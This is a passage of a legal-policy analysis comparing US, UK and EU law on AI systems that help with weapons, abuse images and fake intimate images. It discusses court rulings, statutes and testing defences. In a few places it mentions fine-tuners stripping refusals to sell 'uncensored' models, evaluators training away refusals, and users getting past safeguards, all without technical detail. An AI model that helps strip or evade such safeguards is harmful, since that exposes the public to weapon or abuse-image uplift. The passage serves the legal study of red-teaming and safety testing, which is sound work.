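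The opinion treats the teaching as "integral" to the crime, and not merely helpful, because "but for the proscribed communications, the other person would lack the means" to commit it. Judge Agee compared the lesson to handing over the explosives themselves. If Buckshot had described his plan and Arthur had then sold him a finished bomb, nobody would call the sale free speech, and in Agee's view teaching him to make one was no different.

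This is the weakest part of the opinion. The statute does not require the prosecution to prove that the pupil lacked the means, and "in whole or in part" plainly covers information that makes no difference. Finished explosives are hard to get, but the Justice Department found in 1997 that instructions for making them were not hard to find. In the terms used for AI, the majority assumed that the lesson gave uplift without asking what the baseline was. That may well have been right about Arthur, who had kept some material offline and adapted his advice to a particular house. It is much less safe as a general assumption, because the statute also covers reading aloud from a library book.

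Arthur also objected that ordinary accomplices must want the crime to succeed, whereas limb B requires only knowledge. Agee called this a "distinction without a difference" for free-speech purposes, since someone who deliberately gives the information to a known attacker is helping either way. The majority thought the knowledge requirement protects everybody else, such as a physics teacher whose pupil turns out to belong to a gang but who did not know of any planned attack. If knowledge were as easy to prove as Arthur said, there should have been more cases, but his lawyer had acknowledged that this appeared to be one of the first prosecutions under limb B in the 26 years since Congress passed it.

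At the hearing, Arthur's lawyer raised a harder example, in which someone publishes bomb-making information to a wide audience and later learns that one reader is planning an attack. The lawyer asked whether the speaker must then withdraw the material or face prison. The majority said no, because the speaker must have the knowledge at the time of the teaching or distribution. The opinion gives the example of a person who sends a book to ten people, one of whom then writes back to announce a violent plan. The sender has committed no offence under limb B, because the sender learned of the plan only after the teaching had ended.

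Agee wrote in a footnote that the words "such person" suggested that limb B covers information directed to a specified person or people, and that limb A, which has no such words, was a more natural fit for material sent out to the world in general. The majority said it did not need to decide this, so later courts are free to disagree.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the full Fourth Circuit had reheard the case or that the Supreme Court had taken it up.

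### Judge Gregory's dissent

Judge Roger Gregory accepted that Congress could punish what Arthur did, but he would have struck down limb B because of how it might affect people very unlike Arthur.

Gregory started with the definitions. Courts have held that gasoline counts as an "explosive" under this law even outside a pressurised container, and that releasing methane into the air can create one. Combined with the statute's phrase "pertaining to, in whole or in part", these definitions bring a discussion of how methane is produced within the statute. Its wording also covers a university lecture on potential energy. Gregory and the majority agreed that the mental element would have to narrow the law, but they disagreed about whether requiring knowledge would narrow it enough.

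Gregory thought that knowledge was too easy to prove. American courts let juries infer it from deliberate ignorance, often called wilful blindness. A defendant who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it can be convicted as though he knew. Gregory cited a pharmacist who bought medicines at suspiciously low prices, and a person who received odd deposits and did not ask where they came from. He then imagined a professor who gets a threatening letter from someone who may attend a lecture on combustion, or who notices a T-shirt suggesting a taste for violence. The publisher of a safety manual for demolition crews might get a similar warning about one reader. Either could conceivably be prosecuted for going ahead with the lecture or the manual.

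The T-shirt example is weak. A jury is unlikely to infer from somebody's clothes that the defendant knew of a planned bombing, and wilful blindness usually requires the defendant to believe that the fact is highly probable. But Gregory's point did not depend on convictions, because people who fear prosecution also avoid saying some things that are lawful and useful. The letter is a better example than the majority acknowledged, because it arrives before the lecture and so the timing rule doesn't protect the professor.

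His deeper objection was that limb B makes a speaker's guilt depend on the listener's intent. Speakers always know their own intent, so they can tell whether a law like limb A applies to them. But they can only guess at what an audience intends, so cautious speakers will say less.

Gregory also rejected the "integral" label. He argued that speakers commit extortion or perjury through their words and with criminal intent, which is different from providing information that makes somebody else's crime easier. If a legislature could make speech integral to a crime just by making the speech criminal, the exception would have no limit. He also quoted the 1997 study against the majority, to show that when information is already public, punishing one speaker leaves the listener free to get it somewhere else. This replies directly to the but-for argument, and the majority did not really answer it.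 Several American AI bills deal with the same difficulty by excluding public information from their definitions.

The dissent's but-for argument seems stronger than the result it favored. Striking down all of limb B because of hypothetical professors would also have freed an instructor who sat with a man for three hours and discussed how to kill federal agents.

### What the First Amendment allows

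People usually cite *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) first. In that case, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. One appeals court thought three weeks was too long to count as imminent. Since a serious weapon might take months to build, hardly any instruction offence could meet this test.

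The Fourth Circuit avoided this problem in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin Press had published a manual for contract killers. A man who followed much of its advice murdered three people in Maryland, and their families sued Paladin. For the purposes of an early ruling, Paladin conceded that it had intended to help criminals and had known that some would use the book. The court let the claim go forward, reasoning that *Brandenburg* protects advocacy but that detailed instructions for a crime can be assistance instead. It drew on the Justice Department's study, published earlier that year. Under the ruling, a publisher that means to help murderers is not protected just because it has a large audience. But the court relied heavily on Paladin's concession, and it expressly left open whether knowledge without intent would be enough. The court in *Arthur* answered that question for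 limb B 28 years later.

Five weeks after *Arthur*, a different panel of the same court wrote as though intent were essential. Ali Al-Timimi, a lecturer at an Islamic centre in Virginia, had told a group of young men in September 2001 to join the mujahideen and train with a militant group in Pakistan. Several of them went to the camps. In 2005 a judge sentenced him to life in prison. In *United States v. Al-Timimi* (Wynn, 2026), the panel threw out all his remaining convictions because he had encouraged crime in general terms but had not helped anyone commit a particular one. Wynn wrote that facilitation requires "an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act", and did not mention *Arthur*.

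One can reconcile the two decisions, because prosecutors charged Al-Timimi mainly under the general accomplice law, which requires intent, whereas Congress wrote limb B to require knowledge. But if the First Amendment itself protects assistance given without intent, *Arthur* is wrong. A legislature that wants its law to survive in every American court would require intent and accept that the law will catch very few companies.

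Al-Timimi's case also suggests that the law should treat a chatbot's encouragement separately from its instructions. A chatbot that tells an angry user that violence is justified may do something worse than one that explains a chemical reaction. But a person who said that violence is justified would have a stronger claim to protection than a person who explained the reaction.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for a threat unless the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take it. The Court reasoned that people who worry about misjudging what is legal will censor themselves, and that requiring a guilty state of mind makes this less likely. Gregory later borrowed this reasoning. The decision does not set the standard for weapons instruction, but it does make a criminal law that punishes speech for mere negligence look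 doubtful.

An older decision went the other way. Section 231 of the same code forbids teaching the use of firearms or explosives if the teacher knows or has "reason to know" that someone will use the lesson in a civil disorder. In 1969 another federal appeals court upheld it against an overbreadth challenge. The court discussed the question in about a paragraph and, as Gregory pointed out, did so before *Brandenburg*. The decision would be weak support for copying the British "reason to believe" standard into an American AI law.

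### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment applies to what an AI system produces, a question that a federal trial judge in Florida left open in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service offering conversations with invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son became deeply attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, saying that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She accepted, however, that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

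The legal scholar Peter Salib had already argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is communicating when a model answers. The developer does not choose the words and usually does not know what they will be. On this view, a law against dangerous answers is closer to product safety regulation than to censorship.

One of the two main replies is that developers express something through a model, since they train it to favour some kinds of answer over others. This is not very convincing for an answer that the developer tried to prevent. If company A trained its model to refuse weapons questions, it is hard to see the model's useful help with a weapon as A's message.

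The stronger reply is that listeners have rights of their own, whatever the status of the speaker, as Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post without deciding whether a foreign government had any right to send it. A vaccine researcher who asks a chatbot about a disease could make the same argument. A user plotting an attack has a much weaker claim, but a law that frightened companies into refusing both would restrict the researcher too.

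Whether the output is speech is less important for a statute like limb B than for one that requires less than knowledge. If the output is not speech, the statute is valid without the "integral" exception, and if it is speech, Congress may still, under *Arthur*, punish a person who knowingly gives instructions to an attacker. The answer becomes decisive when a legislature wants to require less than knowledge, because *Counterman* would be a serious obstacle to a negligence offence for speech but would not apply to a defective product.

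A further question is whether published weights are speech, since computers run them and nobody reads them. The nearest case concerns Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns. It lost a challenge to New Jersey's restrictions in a federal appeals court and has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether computer code is protected speech. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reported in September that the justices had told the state to reply. They have not yet decided whether to hear the case, and Josh C, in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, noted that the restrictions stay in force in the meantime. A ruling that functional code gets little or no protection would make it easier to restrict the release of weights, even if a model's answers turned out to be speech.

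### Publishing weights and answering live

Company A published the weights. Limb A does not apply to the company, because it did not want anybody to build a weapon. Limb B probably does not apply either, because the company knew nothing about this user when it released the model. If the police call six months later to say that a downloader is planning an attack, the timing rule protects the company. Its position is like that of the person who sent out ten copies of a book, except that there may be ten million copies of the model, and the model answers follow-up questions.

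The "such person" footnote supports the same conclusion. A may be certain that a few of its users are dangerous, but it cannot identify any of them. A proposal in Florida concerns whether general knowledge of that kind should ever be enough. Under the Justice Department's version of the 1995 wording, A would have been in real difficulty, because it could well have known that somebody would "likely" use the model for a crime.

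A's protection has one gap. Under *Arthur*, distribution is an act that ends, but if A keeps the weights on its own website, each download is arguably a new distribution. Suppose the police tell A on Monday that a named person intends to download the model for an attack, and A leaves the file up and lets that person download it on Tuesday. A then knows who the recipient is and what they intend before the download. The majority said only that it was "not clear" that failing to take material down would be a crime, and its reasoning covered readers who already had their copies. A could block the person's account, but they could get the weights from somebody else.

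A could also argue that a file of numbers is not "information pertaining to" the manufacture of a weapon. This defence might fail because the phrase is broad, but no court seems to have ruled on the question.

Company C has much less protection, because it answers one message at a time. If the user asks ten technical questions and reveals the plan after the tenth answer, the timing rule protects the first ten answers but not the eleventh. By then the user has disclosed the plan to C's service, and C is sending information to one identifiable account. The "such person" requirement, which gives A much of its protection, is therefore no obstacle to prosecuting C.

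The prosecutor must still prove knowledge, and nobody at C had read the conversation. The most obvious response is to argue wilful blindness. That would be hard if C simply had too many conversations to read, because C would need to have believed it highly probable that *this* user was planning an attack. The argument is stronger if C's software had flagged the account and a manager had told staff not to open flagged conversations. As with section 229, the case against C becomes much easier once an employee has read the plan and C leaves the account open. The company could then be fined. To imprison the employee, a prosecutor would still have to show that he or she distributed the information or helped to distribute it, which is difficult when the software would have sent the answer anyway.

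A legislature adapting limb B could deal with that by making it an offence for a company to keep serving a user after learning of the plan. It would then have to say how quickly the company must act.

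## British offences for tools: hacking software and AI image generators

The American teaching offence applies only if the teacher wants a crime to happen or knows a pupil is planning one. Two British laws apply earlier, when someone makes or supplies a tool, even if nobody uses it to do harm. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers hacking software. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, passed in the spring, covers AI systems for making child abuse images and fake intimate pictures.

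Targeting tools is useful because one seller can equip thousands of offenders, and the police don't have to wait for a victim or prove which program caused which injury. But criminals mostly use things that honest people also use, so the law must distinguish a criminal's supplier from a hardware shop. Under section 3A, liability depends on the supplier's state of mind, while under the 2026 Act it depends mainly on what the tool is for. In a weapons law, the choice between these tests would largely decide whether company A, which published a general-purpose model, faced any legal risk.

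### Hacking software

A person commits the section 3A offence by dealing in a tool that they intend somebody to use in a computer crime, supplying a tool that they believe is likely to be used in one, or obtaining a tool for use in one.

The belief limb is the one that troubles security researchers. They test whether a network is safe by attacking it, with the owner's permission, using much the same programs as criminals use. They also publish those programs so that other people can check their own systems. Anyone who publishes a good password-cracking program must realise that some criminals will download it. Whether the program is then "likely" to be used in a crime depends on whether a court considers all the copies together or each one separately. Somebody will almost certainly misuse a copy, but any particular copy may be very unlikely to be misused.

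Prosecutors have guidance on dual-use tools of this kind, but it can't change the words of an offence. A researcher who relies on it therefore depends on the good sense of the prosecutor handling the case.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, has a narrower test, covering tools "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer offences. That wording does not cover a network scanner that administrators use every day, even if it is popular with criminals. But a law based only on design would let off a seller who supplies an ordinary program to a customer he knows is a thief.

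Germany's hacking-tools offence, section 202c of its criminal code, raised the same worry about honest users. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court addressed it by reading the section narrowly, as judges did with another broad text in *Bond*. Until that ruling, anyone who worked with these tools had to guess whether the offence covered them.

### AI models built to make abuse images

Child sexual abuse images were already illegal in Britain, including those made with AI, but the models that produced them were not. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how offenders took off-the-shelf models and trained them further on abuse images or on the likeness of one child. Some sold the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks this material, found a single web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

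Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for" creating such images or facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the section covers both a model's weights on a laptop and a website that runs the model for paying customers. The word "facilitating" probably extends the offence to a set of training images, or a small add-on file, prepared for the purpose. The maximum sentence is five years.

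In the running example, the offence targets the fine-tuner. According to the UK Government, it "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. The text contains no exemption for developers, however. It protects them only because nobody makes a general model "for use" in creating abuse images. A company that built a model for customers who wanted to create such images would also be guilty.

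The section doesn't name a mental element. For making and adapting, the words "for use" largely imply one, since it is hard to build something for a use without having that use in mind. For possession and supply, the prosecutor has to prove what the thing is for, but not that the accused knew. The accused has a defence if they prove that they "did not know, and did not have cause to suspect" what it was, so somebody who had cause to suspect and never looked is guilty. This test resembles the "reason to believe" wording in the British weapons statutes, but those statutes require the prosecutor to prove fault, while this section requires the accused to disprove it. People who receive such a model without asking for it have a separate defence, provided that they don't keep it for an unreasonable time.

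None of this had come into force by late August 2026, and the government had not set a date.

Two neighbouring offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, also not yet in force in August, show other ways to reach the same conduct. Under section 77, anyone who runs, maintains or moderates an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Section 75 extends an existing ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to cover advice on creating these images. Possessing the instructions is enough for an offence, even if the holder has not taught anyone or planned to use them. A weapons law on the same pattern would punish a user for saving a chatbot's answer, whether or not it also affected the company that supplied the chatbot.

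### Fake intimate images and the reasonable person

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images". The press calls these generators nudification tools, and they produce fake intimate pictures of real people. The section does not cover possession alone. The maximum sentence is three years.

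The drafters defined how to decide a tool's purpose more carefully in the image generator offence. The test is whether "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that the accused made or supplied it for the prohibited use. A jury can ignore a company's claim that its app is a swimwear design aid if the name, advertisements and training pictures all suggest otherwise. This is an improvement on the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, under which whether an object is a weapon depends largely on the supplier's own intentions.

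A developer caught by the test still has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The word "all" makes this demanding, because a company could lose the defence by leaving out a single cheap filter it knew about. But unlike a recklessness standard, the defence rewards testing, because a company relying on it needs records of what it tested and fixed.

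The House of Lords also wanted to punish possession. Its amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments*, would have made it a crime to possess software whose "primary purpose" is to create such images. A second offence would have covered possessing any software, even an ordinary photo editor, with the intention of creating one. The House of Commons rejected both as unnecessary, saying that the supply offence and existing duties on websites already delivered "an effective ban on nudification tools". The design is still worth a drafter's attention because it requires proof of intent for tools with many uses, but less proof of the owner's plans for tools with one obvious use.

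| | Section 72: child abuse images | Section 99: fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply |
| What makes the tool unlawful | Somebody made or adapted it for that use | A reasonable person would consider that the accused made, adapted or supplied it for that use |
| Main defence for a supplier | Did not know and had no cause to suspect | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
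| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

It is too early to say how the reasonable-person test works in practice. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), came out only on 15 October.

### Websites, networks and directors

Both sections give internet services the same protection. A network commits no offence by merely carrying other people's data or by keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery. A service that stores a file for a user is also protected if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines an internet service provider broadly enough to include a website where developers share models.

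This settles whether failing to take material down can be a crime in Britain, a question left open in *Arthur*. A British host that learns what a file is and leaves it up loses its protection, and may then be guilty of possessing or supplying it.

Company C would have trouble using this rule, because it covers only information that a user provided. C chose B's model and runs it as its own product, so it looks like a supplier rather than a host. If B's version counted as an unlawful tool, C would need one of the other defences.

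A director is guilty of a company's offence only if he or she consented to or connived at it. Under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, a director's negligence is enough. Both sections apply to British companies acting abroad.

### The chatbot offence that Parliament rejected

The Act doesn't make it a crime to supply a chatbot that generates prohibited content. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, says it does. The mistake is understandable because the bill contained such an offence for several weeks. The Lords added it on 18 March 2026 against the government's wishes, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*.

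One of the Lords' clauses came closer to a weapons law than anything that passed. It would have made it an offence to create, supply or make available an AI chatbot that produces "tactics or target selection" for terrorist offences, threatens national security or "encourages activity which threatens public safety". Two further offences would have covered supplying a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content, and finding a risk but doing nothing about it before release. A companion clause covered illegal content generally and content harmful to children. The maximum sentence was five years in each case.

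Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign, told the Lords that when a chatbot entraps a child, the police have no perpetrator to pursue because they don't recognise the chatbot as a person. She also objected that the regulator has no duty to deal with individual complaints, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a record of the proceedings. Under her clauses, the defendants would be people and companies. For the government, Lord Hanson replied that both sides wanted the same result but disagreed about what would be effective and enforceable. In the April debate, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, he defended a single regulatory approach under the Online Safety Act 2023, the main British law on harmful internet content.

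The Commons removed the clauses, and on 16 April the Lords voted 121 to 115 not to insist on them (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

The government had a point about the drafting. The word "produces" sets no minimum, and a determined user can get almost any chatbot to say something that encourages dangerous activity. The prosecutor would not have had to prove intent, knowledge or carelessness. The defence would have required the company to prove both that it took reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and that users had a clear way to report bad content. One line in the children's clause was evidently missing a negative and, as written, would have required companion chatbots to suggest that users give up other relationships.

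The offence of releasing a chatbot without assessing its risks was much better. It depends on something the company controls, and a court could try the case before anyone was hurt. But the government opposed any compulsory risk assessment in this bill. On 2 March the Lords had voted by 145 to 121 against adding a risk-assessment clause to the child abuse image offence, according to the UK Parliament.

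Parliament instead passed section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and with the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that the Online Safety Act currently doesn't cover a chatbot if users can talk only to the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. The new rules could let Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine the companies, which partly answers Kidron's objection that the government's plans lacked enforcement. They would not necessarily give parents a body to complain to. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they publish draft regulations first.

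The power applies to help with a weapon only if the relevant crime is on the list of priority offences or the answer itself is illegal content. It also covers only AI services, meaning internet services that can generate content. C runs one. A's weights are a downloadable file, and a person who runs them on a home computer isn't using an internet service.

### Permission to test

The obvious way to test whether an image model can produce child abuse images is to ask it for one, but if the model produces one, the tester has committed a serious crime. The UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, written by the Home Office in November 2025, acknowledges that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced "significant legal risk". Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed, or whether a repair had worked.

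Sections 111 and 112 are meant to solve this by allowing the Secretary of State to create defences for people whom the government has authorised to test technology. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge a fee for it, and change, suspend or withdraw it. An authorised tester who breaks the conditions could be charged with a new offence, punishable only with a fine. Both Houses have to approve the general rules, but Parliament has no say over individual authorisations. The Home Office says this is because the technical conditions will have to change as fast as the technology.

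The power has been in force since 29 June 2026. By itself it protects nobody, because a tester needs both regulations and an authorisation.

The list of offences for which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes a testing defence possible also has an odd gap. It includes section 72's offence and the offences of making and possessing the images, but not section 99's offence of making or supplying a nudification tool. A laboratory that only receives such a tool is probably safe, since possession isn't an offence, but a colleague who sends it over for testing has supplied it. That colleague could argue that sending a tool to a laboratory isn't supplying it *for use* as a generator. Ministers can also add the offence to the list.

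A weapons law would create the same difficulty for safety evaluation. To measure whether a model gives uplift, evaluators ask it for help with prohibited things and score the answers. They may also train away its refusals, because otherwise they learn only whether it refuses, and not what a hostile fine-tuner could get out of it. Under wording like section 72's, an evaluator who did this could be charged with adapting a thing for use in making weapons, and then with possessing it. The evaluator would have a defence for acts done to prevent crime, as in both British sections, but would have to prove it at trial. A cautious company lawyer might well advise against running the tests that show which models are dangerous.

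The rejected chatbot clauses instead had a defence for anyone "red-teaming or testing the product" to make sure that it complied with the law. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Nobody would have needed permission in advance. That is better for university researchers and outsiders, whom an official might never get round to authorising, but it also makes it easier for a real offender to claim falsely that they were testing the product.

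A weapons law could reasonably use both an open defence and a requirement for prior permission. Someone who only questions a public chatbot and reports the results could have the open defence. Anyone who removes the refusals from a highly capable model should probably need permission first, with conditions on who may see the results, since a record of successful answers might be as dangerous as the model. The permission should also cover volunteers in uplift trials. A British permission is no defence in a foreign court, so under an international ban states would also have to recognise one another's permissions.

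### What companies A and B would face

Suppose Parliament took section 72, replaced abuse images with CBRN weapons, and left everything else alone.

The new offence would work well against a purpose-built tool. If somebody trained a model to coach buyers through making a prohibited weapon, it would be a crime to make the model, sell it or keep a copy, and the police could act before anyone had started on a weapon. No British weapons statute discussed so far has an offence that fits software as well.

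A, by contrast, built its model for business, study and whatever else customers wanted, and the model's ability to do something dangerous does not mean that A built it for that purpose. Parliament recognised this difference in section 111, which lets authorised testers investigate both whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material and whether anyone "may" use it to do so. The section 72 offence depends only on what somebody made or adapted the thing for. A could therefore publish the model's weights and stay within the law, even with test results showing that the model gives serious help with a weapon.

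This gap matters more for weapons than for images. According to the government, offenders had to optimise ordinary models to get the images they wanted, which gives the law a distinct act to punish. But a model could help with a weapon through the same general scientific ability that makes it useful to a pharmaceutical company, without anyone adapting it. This offence would then not cover the models that most worry governments.

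Section 99's wording would probably not change the result for A, because a reasonable person looking at all the circumstances would see a general-purpose product. But neither section contains the Budapest Convention's word "primarily", so a prosecutor could argue that a thing can be "for use" in several activities at once, and that a model A designed to answer every kind of question is therefore for use in answering dangerous ones. A court should be reluctant to accept that argument, because it would make nearly every developer a criminal, but a drafter could rule it out in a few words.

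If it did succeed, A would have to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. The model's refusals would help, but the prosecutor would reply that A could also have kept the weights private. The jury would then have to decide whether publishing a capable model's weights is ever reasonable, which a legislature should decide instead.

B's position depends on what it was trying to do. Suppose B fine-tuned the model to handle insurance claims and accidentally weakened its refusals, as fine-tuning can do. Section 72's wording doesn't apply, because B didn't adapt the model for use in making weapons, even if it was careless not to check. Section 99's wording probably doesn't apply either. A duty to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning would deal with B much better than a tool offence.

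Now suppose that B deliberately removed the refusals and advertised an "uncensored" model. B would say that its customers wanted frank medical advice and violent fiction. The prosecutor would say that the adaptation's only effect was to unlock answers that A had decided to withhold, some of them about weapons. A court could decide either way under section 72's wording. Section 99's test is more useful because it directs the jury to the circumstances, such as where B advertised and what it told buyers. Because the refusals were the main safeguard, B would also find it very hard to prove that it took all reasonable steps unless it had added its own weapons filter.

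The belief limb of section 3A, rewritten for weapons, would reach further than either of these. Since A supplied the model, its guilt would depend only on whether it believed that weapons use was likely, whatever it built the model for. If a court considered all the copies together, A might be guilty from the day it published a sufficiently capable model, much as it would have been under the 1995 American proposal with the word "likely" in it. If the court considered each copy separately, A would not be guilty and B probably wouldn't be either, even though people who seek out a model without refusals are a riskier group than the general public. A drafter who borrows the limb should specify whether the court must consider the copies together or separately.

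## The EU's 2026 ban on AI systems that produce abuse images: dividing duties along the supply chain

If the British image-generator offences were rewritten for weapons, they would probably not cover company A, because it built a general-purpose model. The EU's ban on AI systems that produce abuse images can also cover general-purpose products. Since 2 December 2026, a company that offers an image generator in the EU without reasonable safeguards against sexual abuse images has risked a fine of tens of millions of euros, even if nobody at the company wanted anyone to make them.

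The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which lists forbidden practices such as social scoring. It was added by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant mainly to simplify the Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had not proposed a ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the national governments, added one in March 2026, and that the Parliament put forward its own version. Earlier in the year, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release.

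The ban covers child sexual abuse material, and also realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

### Three ways to break the ban

The AI Act places most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. Company C is a provider under the Act because it offers a chat service under its own name, although it is a deployer in the everyday sense because it uses B's model to serve the public.

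The purpose rule forbids a provider from marketing a system that it intends for making the banned images. An app sold for undressing classmates in photographs breaks this rule, whatever filters it has.

The safeguards rule is the one that affects ordinary companies. It applies when a system's design, training or abilities make the banned images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse. For example, if a photo-editing app undresses the person in a picture whenever a user types a simple request, its provider is in breach, even if it advertises the app for holiday photos. A one-off result that nobody can reproduce would not put the provider in breach.

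The use rule applies only to deployers who use a system in order to make the banned images. An advertising agency that makes pictures of shoes with an unsafe generator has done nothing wrong, although the generator's provider has. A deployer who produces a banned image by accident does not break the rule either. Private users are not deployers, so a man who makes fake nudes of a neighbour at home is dealt with under criminal law.

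The European Parliament and Council added that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. But a provider breaks the safeguards rule if it puts a system with that ability on the market without safeguards, and an authority can act before anyone has made an abuse image.

The authority does not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the danger, since the test is what was reasonably foreseeable. A fine may still require some fault. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that similar wording in data protection law lets authorities fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it may well read the AI Act the same way.

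### What "reasonable" means

The binding text does not define a reasonable safeguard, but the recitals list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive users. Recitals are the statements of reasons at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret it.

A measure has to be reasonable for the particular system. It is adequate if it matches the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevents the images or sufficiently reduces their likelihood. A company therefore cannot defend a filter that does not work by showing that its competitors use the same one. The provider must also allow for foreseeable ways that users might get round the safeguards.

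A provider that keeps control of its system, for example by running it on a website, may also have to monitor and report misuse. When users get past the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases as an example. A provider can quickly repair a filter on a system it hosts, but once it has published a model's weights, it can only release a better version and hope that people switch to it.

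The Parliament's earlier draft exempted companies with "effective" safety measures, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*. "Effective" suggests judging safeguards by their results, while the final text's "reasonable and adequate" leaves some room for a company whose good safeguards failed. But the final text also requires measures that "reliably" prevent the images, and nobody yet knows how many failures that allows. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on forbidden practices do not cover the new ban.

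In one respect, the EU wording is easier on companies than the British offence of supplying an intimate-image generator. A British supplier has to prove in its defence that it took all reasonable steps. In the EU, the lack of reasonable safeguards is part of the breach, so presumably the authority has to prove it.

The EU also addressed safety testing more directly. The ban on systems that make child abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had lawful authority to act. Recital 13, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives red-teaming to check compliance as an example. Testers still depend on their own country's law, so a laboratory with offices in several countries may have to check the law in each. There is no matching exception for intimate images of adults, but testers can avoid the problem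 by using pictures of people who have consented.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. That may be fair to a small business that made a mistake with an image filter, but it would be a weak deterrent in a weapons law, because a very small company can fine-tune a very capable model.

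The ban is regulatory and carries no prison sentences. The recitals still allow prosecutors to bring criminal charges for the same conduct, provided that the state does not punish anyone twice for it.

According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful. The AI Office, part of the Commission, generally supervises a provider that built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand data and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. C runs somebody else's model, so it would answer to a national authority unless its service is one of the largest platforms.

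That authority may not be ready. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The Brussels Times reported that the Belgian parliament still had to approve a draft law and had set no date for the vote. Unlike most treaties, an EU regulation binds companies without any national statute, but the three governments had apparently not finished appointing an authority to enforce this one.

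### The same rules for weapons: an illustration

No legislature has passed the following text. It only shows what the three rules might look like if they covered help with CBRN weapons.

1. *Purpose:* no company may market an AI system that it intends people to use for help in making CBRN weapons.
2. *Safeguards:* no company may market an AI system if such help is a foreseeable and repeatable result of using it, unless the company has reasonable and adequate measures that reliably prevent the help and correct any misuse.
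3. *Use:* nobody may use an AI system for the purpose of getting or giving such help.

The purpose rule and the use rule would transfer fairly well to a weapons law. Both depend on intent, as most weapons statutes do, so they exclude vaccine researchers and accidental answers. The use rule would also need to cover private individuals, since someone plotting an attack at home is unlikely to be acting in a professional capacity.

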